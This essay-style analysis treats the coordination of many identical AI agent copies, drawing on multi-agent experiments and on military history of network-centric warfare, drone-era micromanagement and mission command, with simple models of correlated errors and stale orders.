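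Language models choose their words partly at random, so two copies do not always give the same answer, but they still agree often enough to cause problems. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026), pairs of copies did well in games that rewarded matching choices. They also tended to match in games that required different choices, where several models did much worse than players following game theory's standard solution.

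*Theory of Scene* (2026) calls this the symmetry trap, because an agent that predicts an identical teammate is only simulating itself. When agents had to choose different targets, naming them leader and follower made no difference. With randomness turned off, they completed no episodes. Asking them to predict each other's choices helped. When they had to choose the same target and several looked equally good, prediction failed because each agent settled the tie at random, and more randomness made this worse. Numbering the agents solved most of the problem on the test machine, but those agents also had a rule that agent 1 goes first. The word "leader" alone does not specify which target the leader should take.

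Anthropic met the same difficulty in ordinary work. In an early version of an experiment on building a game, 30 agents started at the same time, and 18 of them created a branch (a separate line of changes to the code) called "mvp-game-loop". The chance that two randomly picked agents chose the same name was at least 35% (18 × 17 divided by 30 × 29). Aharon and colleagues use this calculation to score coordination. Branch names have to be different, so a high score is bad here, although 35% would be remarkable for agents that had to match without a list of options.

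The agents were just as alike when they had more freedom. When asked to write short fiction on any subject, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When asked to make something impressive, more than half of another group built ray tracers, which draw images by following rays of light, or compilers that can translate their own code. Although these agents could talk to one another, those on similar projects ran into similar failures.

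Similar decisions are most harmful when many agents need the same scarce resource. Anthropic asked agents to manage queues of jobs on a system with limited capacity. When the agents had no other way to coordinate, they wrote programs that tried to submit their jobs 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs.

*Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) explains that agents can safely follow the same random policy as long as their choices are independent. Suppose 100 agents share a resource with room for 60, and each uses it with 60% probability. The number of users will usually be between 50 and 70, so some overloads are inevitable but large ones are rare. If the agents instead all draw the same conclusion from the same record of past crowding, either all 100 use the resource or none do.

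### Building a game together

In later runs, Anthropic tested whether copies could do work in which each depends on the others. Groups of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to make a text-based fantasy game playable on the web. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and all of them shared a forum and a code store. Anthropic measured how many proposed changes the agents merged into the main version of the game, and how much of the code in an agent's files came from other agents.

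The oldest models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, merged a smaller share of their changes as the groups grew. With 80 agents, they proposed 876 and 980 changes but completed few of them. The proposals often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their changes, but largely by keeping to their own files. Only Sonnet 5, the newest model in the test, merged a high share while working on files that other agents had written.

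Anthropic counts staying in separate files as a failure to work together, which seems too harsh. Galbraith would have recognised it as a way to reduce the need for information, and Napoleon's corps also kept out of each other's way. It becomes a failure when the parts have to fit together, as the parts of a game do. None of the games was any good. They did not run at human speed, and their controls were hard to understand.

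Anthropic also tried three prompts for organising the agents. One told them to form teams and work together. Another specified the teams, such as core programming, artistic direction and play-testing, and a third made one agent chief executive and told the others to take assignments from it. The choice made little difference. This is weak evidence against hierarchy, because if every game is bad, we can't judge from their quality which organisation is better. The result does suggest that telling copies to behave like a company is not enough to make them work like one. Cursor had more success with a hierarchy, but it built the division of roles into the system. The tasks and models were different, so the comparison is loose.

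### A hundred judgements or one

A commander of identical copies can ask thousands of them for a second opinion on a doubtful report, but the value of those opinions depends on whether the copies make the same mistakes. Suppose each judge answers a yes-or-no question correctly 70% of the time. If 100 judges err independently, they fail to produce a correct majority on about one question in 45,000. If 100 copies always err together, they are unanimous on every question and wrong on 30% of them, just like one copy.

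Real copies fall between these extremes. Their correlation, *ρ*, is 0 if their errors are independent and 1 if they always err together. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives the variance in the share of *N* judges who are right as *p*(1 − *p*)/*N* multiplied by 1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*, where *p* is the chance that one judge is right. Adding judges makes the first part smaller but the second part larger. The number of independent judges that would give the same variance is

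*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*)

and it can never exceed 1/*ρ*, however many judges there are.

| Correlation | 100 judges are worth | Limit for any number of judges |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | None |
| 0.1 | 9.17 | 10 |
| 0.4 | 2.46 | 2.50 |
| 0.8 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, measured the correlation for 13 small open-weight models on tests of mathematics, knowledge and science. It ranged from 0.53 to 0.97 and averaged 0.78. Increasing the number of voting copies from 2 to 30 raised average accuracy by between 0.3 and 1.3 percentage points, depending on the test. If a model's most common answer to a question is wrong, more votes make that answer more likely to win. Averaging numerical estimates also helped little, because about 87% of the squared error came from bias that a model's copies shared.

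These figures probably exaggerate the problem for the best models of 2026. The models tested had at most 20 billion parameters, and the researchers asked them to answer before explaining their reasoning. Two models reasoned first anyway, and their average correlation was 0.66, compared with 0.81 for the others. Voting among 30 copies improved these two models' accuracy by 7.2 and 2.8 points over a single copy.

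Copies are much more useful when something other than a vote can identify the right answer. On one set of school mathematics problems, a single copy solved 34% of the problems, while 54% were solved by at least one of 30 copies. This helps explain how thousands of copies could do so well at formal proofs, where a proof checker can identify one correct attempt even if many other copies failed in the same way.

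Shared errors also weaken briefing back. A copy of the lead agent will often understand an ambiguous order as the lead meant it, which saves time. But if the lead has misread what a person asked for, a copy that misreads it the same way will explain the order back just as the lead intended, and neither will notice the mistake.

### What variety costs

The obvious remedy is to make the copies less alike, but this gives up some of what made them attractive.

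The simplest way to distinguish identical agents is to put a different number in each one's context. If each of Anthropic's 30 agents had begun its branch names with its own number, no two agents' names would have clashed. Larger differences, such as separate documents or an assigned persona, can also improve the work. In *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026), personas and mixtures of models each helped, and two agents that differed in both outperformed 16 identical ones.

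Giving copies different contexts does not change their weights, however, so a mistake that comes from training can appear in every context. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that ten AI judges were equivalent to only 3.51 independent ones, and that varying the prompt style did not remove their shared errors. Agents with different contexts also lose some of the shared understanding that copies are supposed to have. In another Anthropic experiment, groups of copies often failed to use facts that only one member knew.

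Assigning approaches to agents, as OpenAI did on the Navier–Stokes problem, makes it less likely that they will all try the same thing. But someone has to choose the approaches in advance, and agents may be unable to follow a promising lead outside their assignment.

Anthropic compared two ways of organizing agents to search for security flaws in 15 open-source projects. In one, independent agents searched the parts of the code that Anthropic had assigned to them. In the other, 45 agents with identical prompts shared a forum, decided for themselves where to look and reviewed each other's findings. A separate agent judged whether each flaw was genuine and new. Both groups ran Mythos Preview. The independent agents found 21 flaws using 6.5 million tokens, while the group with the forum found 266 using 27 million, about three times as many per token.

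Much of that advantage came from searching more code. About half of the 266 flaws were outside the core code that Anthropic had told the independent agents to search, and within the core code the two methods found flaws at comparable rates. Still, the agents in the group built their own tools and specialised in different kinds of flaw, so identical agents can become different by seeing one another's work, even if nobody assigns them roles. The group used four times as many tokens but missed 9 of the 21 flaws that the independent agents found, which is a good reason to use both methods.

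Mixing models changes the weights as well, but different models still often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the errors of more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

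In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences were logically related. The panel was equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. When all nine models agreed, they were right 91% of the time, while nine independent judges of similar accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. The panel barely beat its best member on one set of questions and did worse on two others. Similarly, in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%.

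These results compare a mixture with its best member, so they don't contradict the finding that two different agents can beat 16 identical ones. In Fortuna and Bertalanič's tests, the best panel of five models was 22 points more accurate than its average member and about 4 points less accurate than its strongest. For questions with one right answer, a developer who knows which model is best should probably copy it, and mixing is more useful to one who doesn't know. On numerical estimates, however, five small models of different makes had a lower average error together than the best of them had alone, because their biases partly cancelled out.

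A mixed force is also harder to coordinate, since models from one family are better at matching each other's choices without communicating. Hanson expects employers to accept this difficulty and build work teams that combine different sources of information and styles of thinking, even though he thinks copies in the same clan will trust each other deeply. He also expects firms to need strong rules against clan nepotism.

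A language model can be too lenient when it checks the work of similar models. When Kim and colleagues had one model mark the answers of others, it overrated models less accurate than itself, particularly those from the same company, because it accepted mistakes that it would also have made. A collective could therefore use copies of the best model for most of the work and a different model to check it. The checker would still share some of the copies' errors, but fewer than the copies share with each other.

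Developers may also be able to train copies to coordinate. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) predicted that teams of agents would stop relying on elaborate prompts. Sonnet 5's results in the game-building runs fit that prediction, although Anthropic did not say what caused the difference. Such training would keep the copies identical while teaching all of them when to act differently. Their judgements would still not be independent, because any mistake in the training would affect every copy.

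## Sensors, networks and the fog of war

Identical subordinates who share a goal can still work against each other when each sees something different, as the two copies sharing one test machine did. In the 1990s American officers hoped to remove this problem from war through network-centric warfare, which meant showing every unit the same up-to-date picture of the battlefield. AI developers can now try something similar far more cheaply, because agents can write their notes to a memory that every other agent can read.

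### The network-centric claim

Admiral William Owens, then the second-highest-ranking American officer, described the necessary equipment in *The Emerging U.S. System-of-Systems* (1996). He divided it into sensors, the computers and communications that turn sensor reports into assignments, and precision weapons. The armed services planned and paid for these separately, and he thought they overlooked how much each added to the others. He expected them together to provide "dominant battle space knowledge", a phrase he used to cover everything from automatic recognition of targets to knowledge of the enemy's plans.

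*Network Centric Warfare* (Alberts, Garstka and Stein, 1999) explained how this knowledge would change the way a force behaves. According to a summary by AFCEA, an association for people who work in military communications, a 2001 Pentagon report to Congress set out the argument as a chain of causes. Good links lead units to share more information, which improves the information and gives the units a common view of the situation. They can then coordinate without waiting for headquarters, which the theory calls self-synchronization. As a result, they act faster and the force achieves much more.

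The units also need to understand their commander's intent, so the theory amounts to mission command with better information. If two ships see the same ten boats and know they must stop all of them from reaching the shore, each can tell which boats the other is likely to take.

Alberts and his co-authors had some evidence, though it came from peacetime trials, one of them partly simulated. When the US Air Force gave F-15 fighters data links that showed every pilot the positions of friendly and enemy aircraft, the ratio of kills to losses more than doubled. In an exercise off Korea in October 1998, Army helicopters, Navy aircraft and other units used a common picture to practise stopping hundreds of North Korean special forces boats. They finished in half the usual time and let through only about a tenth as many boats as usual. Both trials involved aircraft or boats, which radar can find much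 more easily than infantry in a town.

*Network Centric Warfare* also describes a case in which a link made things worse. In a 1978 exercise, American F-14 crews had Australian bombers on their own radar, but a controller on a ship sent the crews after targets that did not exist, and the bombers got through.

### The square law

Another AFCEA article calls Metcalfe's Law the fundamental principle of network-centric thinking. The law, named after Robert Metcalfe, the inventor of the Ethernet networking standard, holds that a network's potential value grows with the square of its membership. The usual illustration is the fax machine. One machine is useless, two allow two kinds of transmission (from the first to the second and back), and three allow six. *N* machines allow *N*(*N* − 1), which is twice the number of channels between them because each channel works in both directions.

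The law thus counts possible exchanges as a benefit, although their number is also what makes a large force hard to coordinate. It counts them correctly, but it measures value only if every exchange is equally useful. Alberts and colleagues call this "a gross oversimplification" in their own appendix. They expect that most possible exchanges will never happen and that a few groups that communicate intensely will produce most of the value. If each member can usefully follow only 20 others, *N* members have 20*N* useful links, and doubling the membership only doubles the number of useful links.

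Another calculation in the book gives a very different curve. Suppose a planner needs one piece of information, and each source independently has a 5% chance of holding it. The chance that at least one of *n* sources has it is 1 − 0.95ⁿ. The book stops at 25 sources, but the formula is easy to extend to more.

| Sources | Chance that at least one has the information |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 23% |
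| 10 | 40% |
| 25 | 72% |
| 50 | 92% |
| 100 | 99% |

The second fifty sources add only about seven percentage points to the chance that at least one has the answer, and the planner still has to find it. On average, only five of the 100 sources have it. If all 100 send reports, the planner may be worse off than with 25, particularly if some of the reports are wrong. Alberts and his co-authors did warn that connecting forces without changing their organisation and training could make them perform worse.

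### Exercises and the war in Iraq

The best-known result in the theory's favour came from the Stryker brigade, a US Army unit with digital links throughout. In a 2005 case study, Daniel Gonzales and colleagues at RAND, a research institute, compared its training attack on a mock town with that of a light infantry brigade. The light infantry lost about ten soldiers for every enemy casualty, and the Stryker brigade about one. But the Stryker brigade also had wheeled armoured vehicles and its own reconnaissance squadron, so only part of the difference can be due to the network.

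In the summer of 2002 the Pentagon tested its ideas in Millennium Challenge, a $250 million exercise that combined live forces with simulation. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, commanded the enemy, a fictional state in the Persian Gulf. He expected the Americans to listen to his radios, so he sent orders by motorcycle courier. He struck first with cruise missiles and swarms of small boats, and sank sixteen American ships in the simulation, including an aircraft carrier.

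The organisers refloated the fleet and started again, which was reasonable because thousands of live troops were waiting on a fixed schedule. But they also restricted what Van Riper could do, for instance by making him expose his air-defence radars, and he gave up his command in protest. The later American success is therefore poor evidence for the theory. His own attack was a single simulated run, and a real fleet might have done better, but the couriers were a cheap and realistic way to avoid sending signals that American sensors could detect.

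The following spring an American battalion fought a real enemy it knew little about. On 2 April 2003, Lieutenant Colonel Ernest Marcone's tanks captured a bridge over the Euphrates south-west of Baghdad, codenamed Objective Peach. Marcone had about 1,000 soldiers, 30 tanks and 14 other armoured fighting vehicles. He later told the magazine *Technology Review* that he had almost no information about Iraqi strength, apart from an intercepted message that one brigade was coming from the airport. In the early hours of 3 April, three brigades attacked from different directions, with at least 5,000 soldiers, 25 to 30 tanks and some 70 other armoured vehicles. Concentrated armour in fairly open country is the easiest target for airborne sensors to find. The Americans held the bridge because they were better trained and equipped, and had air support.

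Marcone's division had an excellent picture of its own side. John Garstka, who co-wrote *Network Centric Warfare*, told AFCEA that the force's ability to share information had improved between tenfold and a hundredfold, but admitted that its view of the enemy was much less clear because friendly and enemy positions were on different networks. Joining the networks would have helped units that had not received what headquarters knew, but it would not have shown them Iraqi brigades that nobody had reported.

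The network mapped American vehicles better than enemy ones because it relied on the crews' cooperation. A friendly tank carries a transmitter that reports its position, and its crew wants headquarters to know where it is. An enemy crew hides, moves at night and sets up decoys.

Success in the war's major combat operations did not depend on complete knowledge. *Army Network-Enabled Operations* (Bonds, Peters and colleagues, 2012) concluded that networked information had given American forces a tremendous advantage in them, allowing the forces to move faster and attack more aggressively. A battalion that knows where its neighbours are can move quickly without shooting them, even if it knows little about the enemy.

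### What the critics got right

In *Crack in the Foundation*, finished while American troops were in Iraq, Herbert McMaster, then a lieutenant colonel, objected that these plans for future forces assumed commanders would know nearly everything (McMaster, 2003). He praised the equipment itself for its effect on the invasion then under way. One official definition of dominant knowledge included the ability to predict the enemy's next actions and the outcomes of combat with very high confidence.

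McMaster found a contradiction in the Pentagon's new concept for joint operations. The concept described future enemies as adaptive, hard to predict and skilled at avoiding American strengths. It then reduced them to "a system of nodes and linkages" that American intelligence would understand, without explaining how those obstacles would disappear. It acknowledged a contest for information but assumed that American forces would win it.

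Owens had anticipated part of this objection. He wrote that his system offered neither omniscience nor omnipotence, and that a side only needs to suffer less from fog and friction than its opponent. That is much easier to defend than a claim of near-certainty. But he also expected to know the opponent's plans, which cameras cannot show and which the opponent may change after seeing what the Americans do.

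Pietrucha, a US Air Force colonel with 156 combat missions, raised a different objection in *Living With Fog and Friction* (2016). He argued that every new source and link is another possible cause of error, and that a few useful reports can get lost among incomplete, mistaken and deliberately false ones. He also thought that whoever has to make a decision, at whatever level, usually already has the information to make it well. A flight of four fighters, for example, gets nearly everything it needs from its own sensors and nearby units. In his experience, higher command never supplied information that solved an immediate tactical problem, but it often sent instructions that got in the way.

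Pietrucha's experience fits the F-14 crews in 1978 better than the F-15 pilots, whose data links helped them. One explanation is that the F-15 pilots received the positions of nearby aircraft directly, while the F-14 crews received a controller's mistaken conclusion. A link is more useful when it carries observations the recipient can check against what they see.

*Information Technology and Military Power* (2020), by the political scientist and former naval intelligence officer Jon Lindsay, gave the broadest account of why information systems disappoint. Lindsay argued that the systems create friction of their own. Units use incompatible formats, staff copy data from one program into another, and people spend time updating the picture of the war that they could spend studying the war itself. In Iraq he worked with a special operations unit that used its databases mostly to find and raid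 individuals, as it preferred to do. The system produced a lot of accurate information about suspects but much less about the tribal politics that mattered to the wider campaign.

Lindsay also found cases where such systems succeeded, including the Royal Air Force's Fighter Command in 1940. Radar stations sent their reports to a filter room, where staff resolved duplicates and errors into a single track for each formation and passed it to the controllers who directed the fighters, so no controller had to read every radar report. The task was narrow and changed little from day to day, and the whole organisation had adapted to it.

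### Surveillance over Ukraine

The war in Ukraine has come closer than any earlier war to the constant surveillance that Owens imagined. Ukraine's DELTA system began as a digital map and became a shared platform for the country's entire military. *Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management* (Matei and Reed, 2025) describes one DELTA program that looks for enemy equipment in thousands of video streams at once, and another that processes drone footage so that analysts can identify targets. In a NATO exercise in July 2024, DELTA exchanged data with 15 command systems from ten countries.

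This has made it very dangerous to gather vehicles near the front. Both armies responded by spreading out, hiding under trees and in cellars, and sending infantry forward in groups of two or three. *Network Centric Warfare* had predicted that if weapons could reliably destroy anything visible, the battlefield would become "a place to play hide and seek". Surveillance reduced uncertainty about tanks in the open, but much remained about small groups of soldiers in ruined buildings.

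Surveillance did not end surprise either. In August 2024 Ukraine assembled several brigades near the border and invaded Russia's Kursk region, even though Russia had drones and satellites. Seeing troops near a border does not reveal whether they will defend it or cross it. This supports McMaster's view that sensors cannot reveal an enemy's plans, while the losses of massed armour support Owens's view that they can find targets.

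Matei and Reed think the next improvement will come from sending people less information. They cite research in which more information improves decisions up to a point and then makes them worse. In their design, units in the field send detailed data upwards, AI condenses it, and each commander receives only what the job requires. They open with a Ukrainian captain who has to look at one alert, about an armoured column three kilometres away, while analysts elsewhere study the whole area. Software does the filtering that people did in Fighter Command's filter room. This works well for the captain as long as the software selects the right alert, but a commander who never sees the discarded reports will find it hard to tell when it has selected the wrong one.

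### A picture too large to read

Agents that write software or prove theorems are in a better position than Marcone's battalion. They usually most need to know about each other's work, which nobody is trying to conceal. A computer can also give every agent that asks an exact copy of a note, so the note does not change as it passes through ten intermediaries.

But copying a note into storage does not put it into an agent's context, and no agent in a collective as large as OpenAI's could read everything the others wrote. Developers must therefore decide how each agent finds the parts it needs.

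*AgentFugue* (Hu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) used something like a staff. When an agent has filled its working space, a separate model writes a short note, visible to the other agents, on what the agent established, tried or ruled out. If a note looks useful, another agent can send the separate model a question about that work, and the model reads the full record and replies. On difficult web searches, a single agent answered 56.2% of questions correctly. Two agents answered 59.0% correctly under a planner that merged their results at the end, and 71.2% with the shared notes. The separate model was specially trained for this job, so the gain did not come from sharing alone.

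### Searching the collective's memory

In *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* (October 2026), Qi, Zhao and colleagues tested much larger groups. Their system, ScaleMAS, has no lead agent, assigned roles or direct messages. Agents publish notes to a shared store, search it, and open particular notes by address. A search returns at most a fixed number of notes, so its results take up the same limited space in an agent's context whether the store holds a hundred notes or a million.

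The order of the results decides what an agent will read. Each note's score is

citation weight + relevance

where relevance measures how well the words match the search, on a scale that gives the best match 1. A new note has a citation weight of zero. Each later note that cites it moves the weight a fixed fraction of the way towards 1, and all weights shrink steadily with time. If the fraction were one-fifth, a first citation would raise the weight to 0.2 and a second to 0.36, before any shrinking. A note that agents keep building on therefore rises in the results, and one they have abandoned sinks. An agent that cites a note must state what the note contributed, or the system refuses the new note.

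Qi and colleagues tested groups of up to 128 agents, all running a small model with 9 billion parameters, on two tasks. In one, the agents looked for 20 contradictions that the researchers had planted in software documentation. In the other, called FATE-M, they wrote formal proofs.

| Agents | Contradictions found | Theorems proved |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.1% | 24.0% |
| 16 | 29.4% | 56.0% |
| 128 | 50.9% | Just under 60% |

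Performance at finding contradictions improved each time the researchers doubled the number of agents, while gains in theorem proving had nearly stopped at 16 agents. Two other arrangements, in which agents read everything the others produced, never found more than 7% of the contradictions. In one of these, going from two agents to 16 on a web research task raised token use per question from 5.6 million to 48.5 million, but accuracy stayed between 28% and 32%.

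Even the better result falls far short of Metcalfe's Law. Between 16 and 128 agents, the number of possible exchanges rises about 68-fold, from 240 to 16,256, while the share of contradictions found rises by less than three-quarters. The task also suits large groups unusually well. It was designed to reward combining scattered information, and its scoring did not penalise false reports, so an extra agent's wrong guesses could not lower the score.

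On the web research task, about half of the improvement came from agents reading each other's notes, and the rest came from each agent keeping better notes of its own. Four agents with the full system scored 55.1%, four that could read only their own notes scored 46.8%, and four ordinary agents without a store scored 38.0%. With eight agents, about a quarter of correct answers relied on a document that the answering agent had never opened.

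Ranking mattered as much as storage. Without the citation weights, the scores of eight agents fell from 60.0% to 40.8% on web research and from 23.1% to 9.7% on contradictions. Ordering the matching notes at random worked about as well as ordering them by relevance alone. Fighter Command needed a room full of people to judge which reports to trust, but the agents did much of that judging as a by-product of citing what they used.

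The store also made the collective less dependent on any one agent. Adding an agent that failed at every step left the others about as successful as before, because none of them were waiting for it. An agent's published findings stayed available even if the agent stopped.

### Facts that only one agent has

A searchable store helps an agent that knows what to look for. Anthropic tested a harder case, in which a group does not know that one of its members holds the decisive fact. Groups of four agents discussed a choice between two options, such as two candidates for a job, and then voted. The facts they all shared favoured the wrong option, but each agent also had facts of its own, and these pointed to the right option when combined. Psychologists call this kind of problem a hidden profile, and groups of people often fail at it because they talk mostly about what everyone already knows.

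Groups running Mythos 5 chose correctly in about 85% of 400 trials. Groups running the other models did so in only 17% to 36%, worse than the 50% expected from chance, because their discussions confirmed the wrong choice suggested by the facts they all had. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. The agents could therefore reason well enough about the evidence, but in groups they either didn't share the decisive facts or gave way once the others seemed to agree.

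Paying more attention to lone dissenters would help here, but it would be dangerous if the dissenter were wrong or lying. In another experiment, Anthropic gave one agent a series of ten to fifteen decisions, such as which of two routes to take. The agent could not see the routes and relied on four scripted scouts, whose reports partly overlapped. One scout lied at a fixed rate. Nobody warned the agent that a source might be unreliable, so it could find out only by noticing that the liar contradicted the others. At higher rates of lying, Mythos 5's accuracy stayed near 85%, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%.

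Anthropic points out that making agents generally more trusting or more suspicious would fix one of these failures and worsen the other. People use reputations, courts and peer review to decide whom to believe about what. ScaleMAS gives notes a reputation but hides who wrote them, so an agent cannot learn to distrust a particular source and can only follow the citations and check the evidence. Ranking by citation could also bury a decisive fact that one agent has just found, since no other agent has cited it yet and the popular notes may all support the wrong answer. Qi and colleagues did not test their system on a hidden profile.

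When all the facts fit in one context window, the simplest remedy is to give them to a single agent instead of having several agents discuss them. No army could do this, because a general cannot absorb everything four colonels know by copying their notes. In a collective of thousands, the facts will not fit, so they must be summarized first, and a summary that keeps what most agents reported will leave out any fact that only one agent had.

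## Choosing who decides

When a summary leaves out the one fact that matters, whoever knows that fact may be better placed to decide than the superior who reads the summary. Advocates of network-centric warfare expected networks to help junior officers decide for themselves. But networks also let superiors see what their subordinates see and contact them immediately, which may tempt superiors to make the decisions themselves.

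### Command helicopters over Vietnam

American commanders in Vietnam had good radios, and helicopters could quickly take them over a battle. In *Command in War*, Van Creveld describes how a company commander in a firefight might have his battalion commander circling above him, the brigade commander above that, and the division commander higher still. Each wanted to know what was going on, and the quickest way to find out was to radio the company commander, who had the least time to spare of any of them and so had to explain the battle several times.

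None of these officers was being unreasonable, since each was responsible for what happened to the company. If only one company in a division was fighting, commanders at every level had just one battle to watch.

Van Creveld also described a pathology of information, in which headquarters collected more reports than anyone could use. *Knowledge Was Power in Vietnam* recounts a similar experience among civilian officials in Washington. In September 1963, President Kennedy sent a list of questions to his general in Saigon. White House staff then discovered that General Maxwell Taylor, in Washington, had cabled the general to tell him which questions to answer and how. The staff asked for their own cable machines to catch such messages, and the military readily agreed. The next day about fourteen machines arrived in the White House basement and began printing millions of words a day. The staff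 had asked for every cable when they needed only a few, and nobody could read them all, so they soon gave the machines up.

### Generals watching drone video

Forty years later, a general could watch the fighting by video instead of from a helicopter. *Tactical Generals* (Singer, 2009) describes a four-star general who spent two hours watching video from a Predator drone. He saw two insurgent leaders slip into a compound and armed men come and go. Once convinced that the compound was a legitimate target, he ordered the strike and even chose the size of the bomb.

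Singer collected several cases like this. In Baghdad, a brigadier general watching a raid on video radioed a special forces captain four levels below him and told him where to put individual soldiers. During one battle in Iraq, four generals told the same battalion commander where to position his units. A Marine officer in Afghanistan took a town 50 miles away after receiving conflicting orders from three senior commanders. One told him to seize the town, another to seize only the road outside it, and the third not to go more than five miles from his base.

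Watching from a distance can also make commanders overconfident. During Operation Anaconda in Afghanistan in 2002, American commanders watched live video of al-Qaeda fighters crossing a mountain and took them for Americans, because the plan had put Americans there. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, General Tommy Franks saw no Iraqi units near several of his own on a digital map and concluded that his troops were idle. The troops were in one of the hardest fights of the invasion, against small groups of irregulars who were not marked on the map. As Marcone found at Objective Peach, the network showed American forces much better than enemy ones.

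While the four-star general was choosing a bomb, nobody was doing his job, because a captain cannot make a general's strategic decisions. Intervention can also leave junior officers with less practice. A former Predator squadron commander told Singer that a general might save the day the first time he stepped in, but the lieutenant would learn to think the people in the rear were smarter. That lieutenant, he said, would one day be a colonel who had never made such decisions. The Marine Corps Association's *Decentralized Decision Making* also identifies resentment and dependency among subordinate leaders as problems.

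StrategyPage's *Leadership* (2016) partly blames the interference on a change of generations. When the Pentagon gave the Joint Chiefs of Staff a centre for watching and sometimes directing combat in real time in 2004, senior commanders no longer remembered being micromanaged as platoon leaders in Vietnam. This explanation is only a commentator's guess. Singer's cases are anecdotes, mostly from the officers who had to put up with the interference, and they don't show how often it helped.

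### What a superior should keep

The four-star general had a reasonable defence. He would be accountable if the bomb killed civilians, and nobody knew his intent better than he did. The second point is serious because the company commanders in Shattuck's study did what their superiors expected only about half the time. He also had time to wait, because the insurgents stayed in the compound for two hours. An Air Force officer told Singer about another occasion, when information that could have saved lives sat in someone's email queue for six hours.

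Central control is easiest to defend when a small action could have large political consequences. President Johnson insisted on personally approving targets in North Vietnam. Air & Space Forces Magazine describes this as micromanagement, but Johnson was trying to keep the war from spreading to China or the Soviet Union, and a wing commander was in no position to judge what either government would tolerate. The risk of a wider war was a good reason for the president to control targets near the Chinese border, but a weaker reason for him to control every bridge and depot.

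Hill and Niemi (2017), in *The Trouble with Mission Command*, propose a general rule. The decision should go to whoever can make the best choice in time for it to matter, whether that is a battalion commander at the front or a staff officer far away. They list what should move it in each direction:

| Reasons to decide higher up | Reasons to decide lower down |
|---|---|
| Failure would have strategic consequences | The force has to adapt |
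| The problem is complex | The decision is urgent |
| Learning by mistakes is expensive | Much of the relevant information never gets into reports |
| Few operations are under way | Many operations are under way |
| | Communications are poor |

A superior can keep one decision without taking over the whole job. The captain who sent a platoon to secure the stone bridge let the lieutenant choose how to do it, but required him to get permission before blowing up the bridge.

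Governments may also want central control for their own sake, and one that fears its own officers may accept a slower army to keep it. RAND's *How Chinese Military Decisions About Adopting Mission Command Could Affect a Future...* (2026) finds that some Chinese military researchers want mission command because of the growing demands of future warfare, but that this conflicts with Beijing's preference for centralised political control.

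### How orders go stale

A simple model shows how delay affects the choice. It is an illustration with made-up numbers. Suppose the situation has a probability *p* of changing in any hour, and that any change makes the current order wrong. An order takes *d* hours, counting the time for the report to go up, the superior to decide and the order to come down. The chance that nothing changes in that time is (1 − *p*)ᵈ, so the chance that the order is stale when it arrives is

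1 − (1 − *p*)ᵈ

| Chance of change in an hour | Six-hour delay | One-hour delay | Six-minute delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 47% | 10% | 1% |
| 50% | 98% | 50% | 7% |
| 99% | Almost 100% | 99% | 37% |

A subordinate who decides on the spot avoids this delay, but may choose something that conflicts with the superior's purpose or a neighbour's plans. The superior should delegate when

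chance of a stale order × its cost > chance of divergence × its cost

Shattuck's battalion commanders judged that 47% of their subordinates' decisions diverged from their intent. By coincidence, this is also the chance of a stale order when *p* is 0.1 and *d* is 6. With both risks at 47%, a superior should delegate if a stale order would do more harm than a divergent decision. If better communications cut the delay to six minutes, he should delegate only if a stale order would do about 45 times as much harm as a divergent decision. The tactical general's behaviour makes some sense, then, if he can decide in six minutes and the enemy changes plans no faster than before.

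When *p* is high, commanders often do the opposite of what the model implies they should. *Beyond Auftragstaktik* (Lythgoe 2020), an article by a US Army officer, notes that many commanders tighten control when they are uncertain, although that is when subordinates most need to respond to surprises.

AI agents make the delay much shorter, but they also change the situation faster, because much of what each agent has to react to is other agents' work. If messages travel 60 times faster and the situation also changes 60 times as often, as many orders will be stale as before. At its peak, Cursor's browser project made about 1,000 commits an hour. At that rate, agents would make about 100 commits in the six minutes a lead agent might take to read a report, decide and reply. If each commit independently had a 1% chance of making the lead's order wrong, the order would be stale 63% of the time,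 compared with 1% of the time if the chance were 0.01%. Faster messages alone are therefore no reason to centralise, because how far the agents' work overlaps matters as much as how fast they can send messages.

### Adapting and staying consistent

The stale-order model treats divergence as a fixed risk, but the risk depends partly on how well subordinates can keep each other informed. The economists Dessein and Santos (2006) modelled this problem with team theory in *Adaptive Organizations*. In their model, each specialist in an organisation has a task and learns something about it that nobody else can see. The specialist can adapt to this information or stick to a plan agreed in advance. Sticking to the plan keeps everyone consistent without communication. Adapting suits the task better, but the other specialists then need to hear about the change, and messages sometimes fail.

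A simple case shows the trade-off. Suppose the best action for a specialist's task turns out to be a distance *x* from the plan, and the specialist moves a distance *a* towards it. The task then loses (*x* − *a*)² because the action still doesn't quite fit. There are *m* other specialists, and each understands the message about the change with probability *c*. Any who do not will still act on the original plan, at a cost of *a*² each. The expected loss is

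(*x* − *a*)² + *m*(1 − *c*)*a*²

and it is smallest when the specialist moves this fraction of the way:

*a*/*x* = 1 / (1 + *m*(1 − *c*))

| Other specialists | No communication | 90% of messages understood | 99.9% understood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 91% | 99.9% |
| 9 | 10% | 53% | 99% |
| 999 | 0.1% | 1% | 50% |

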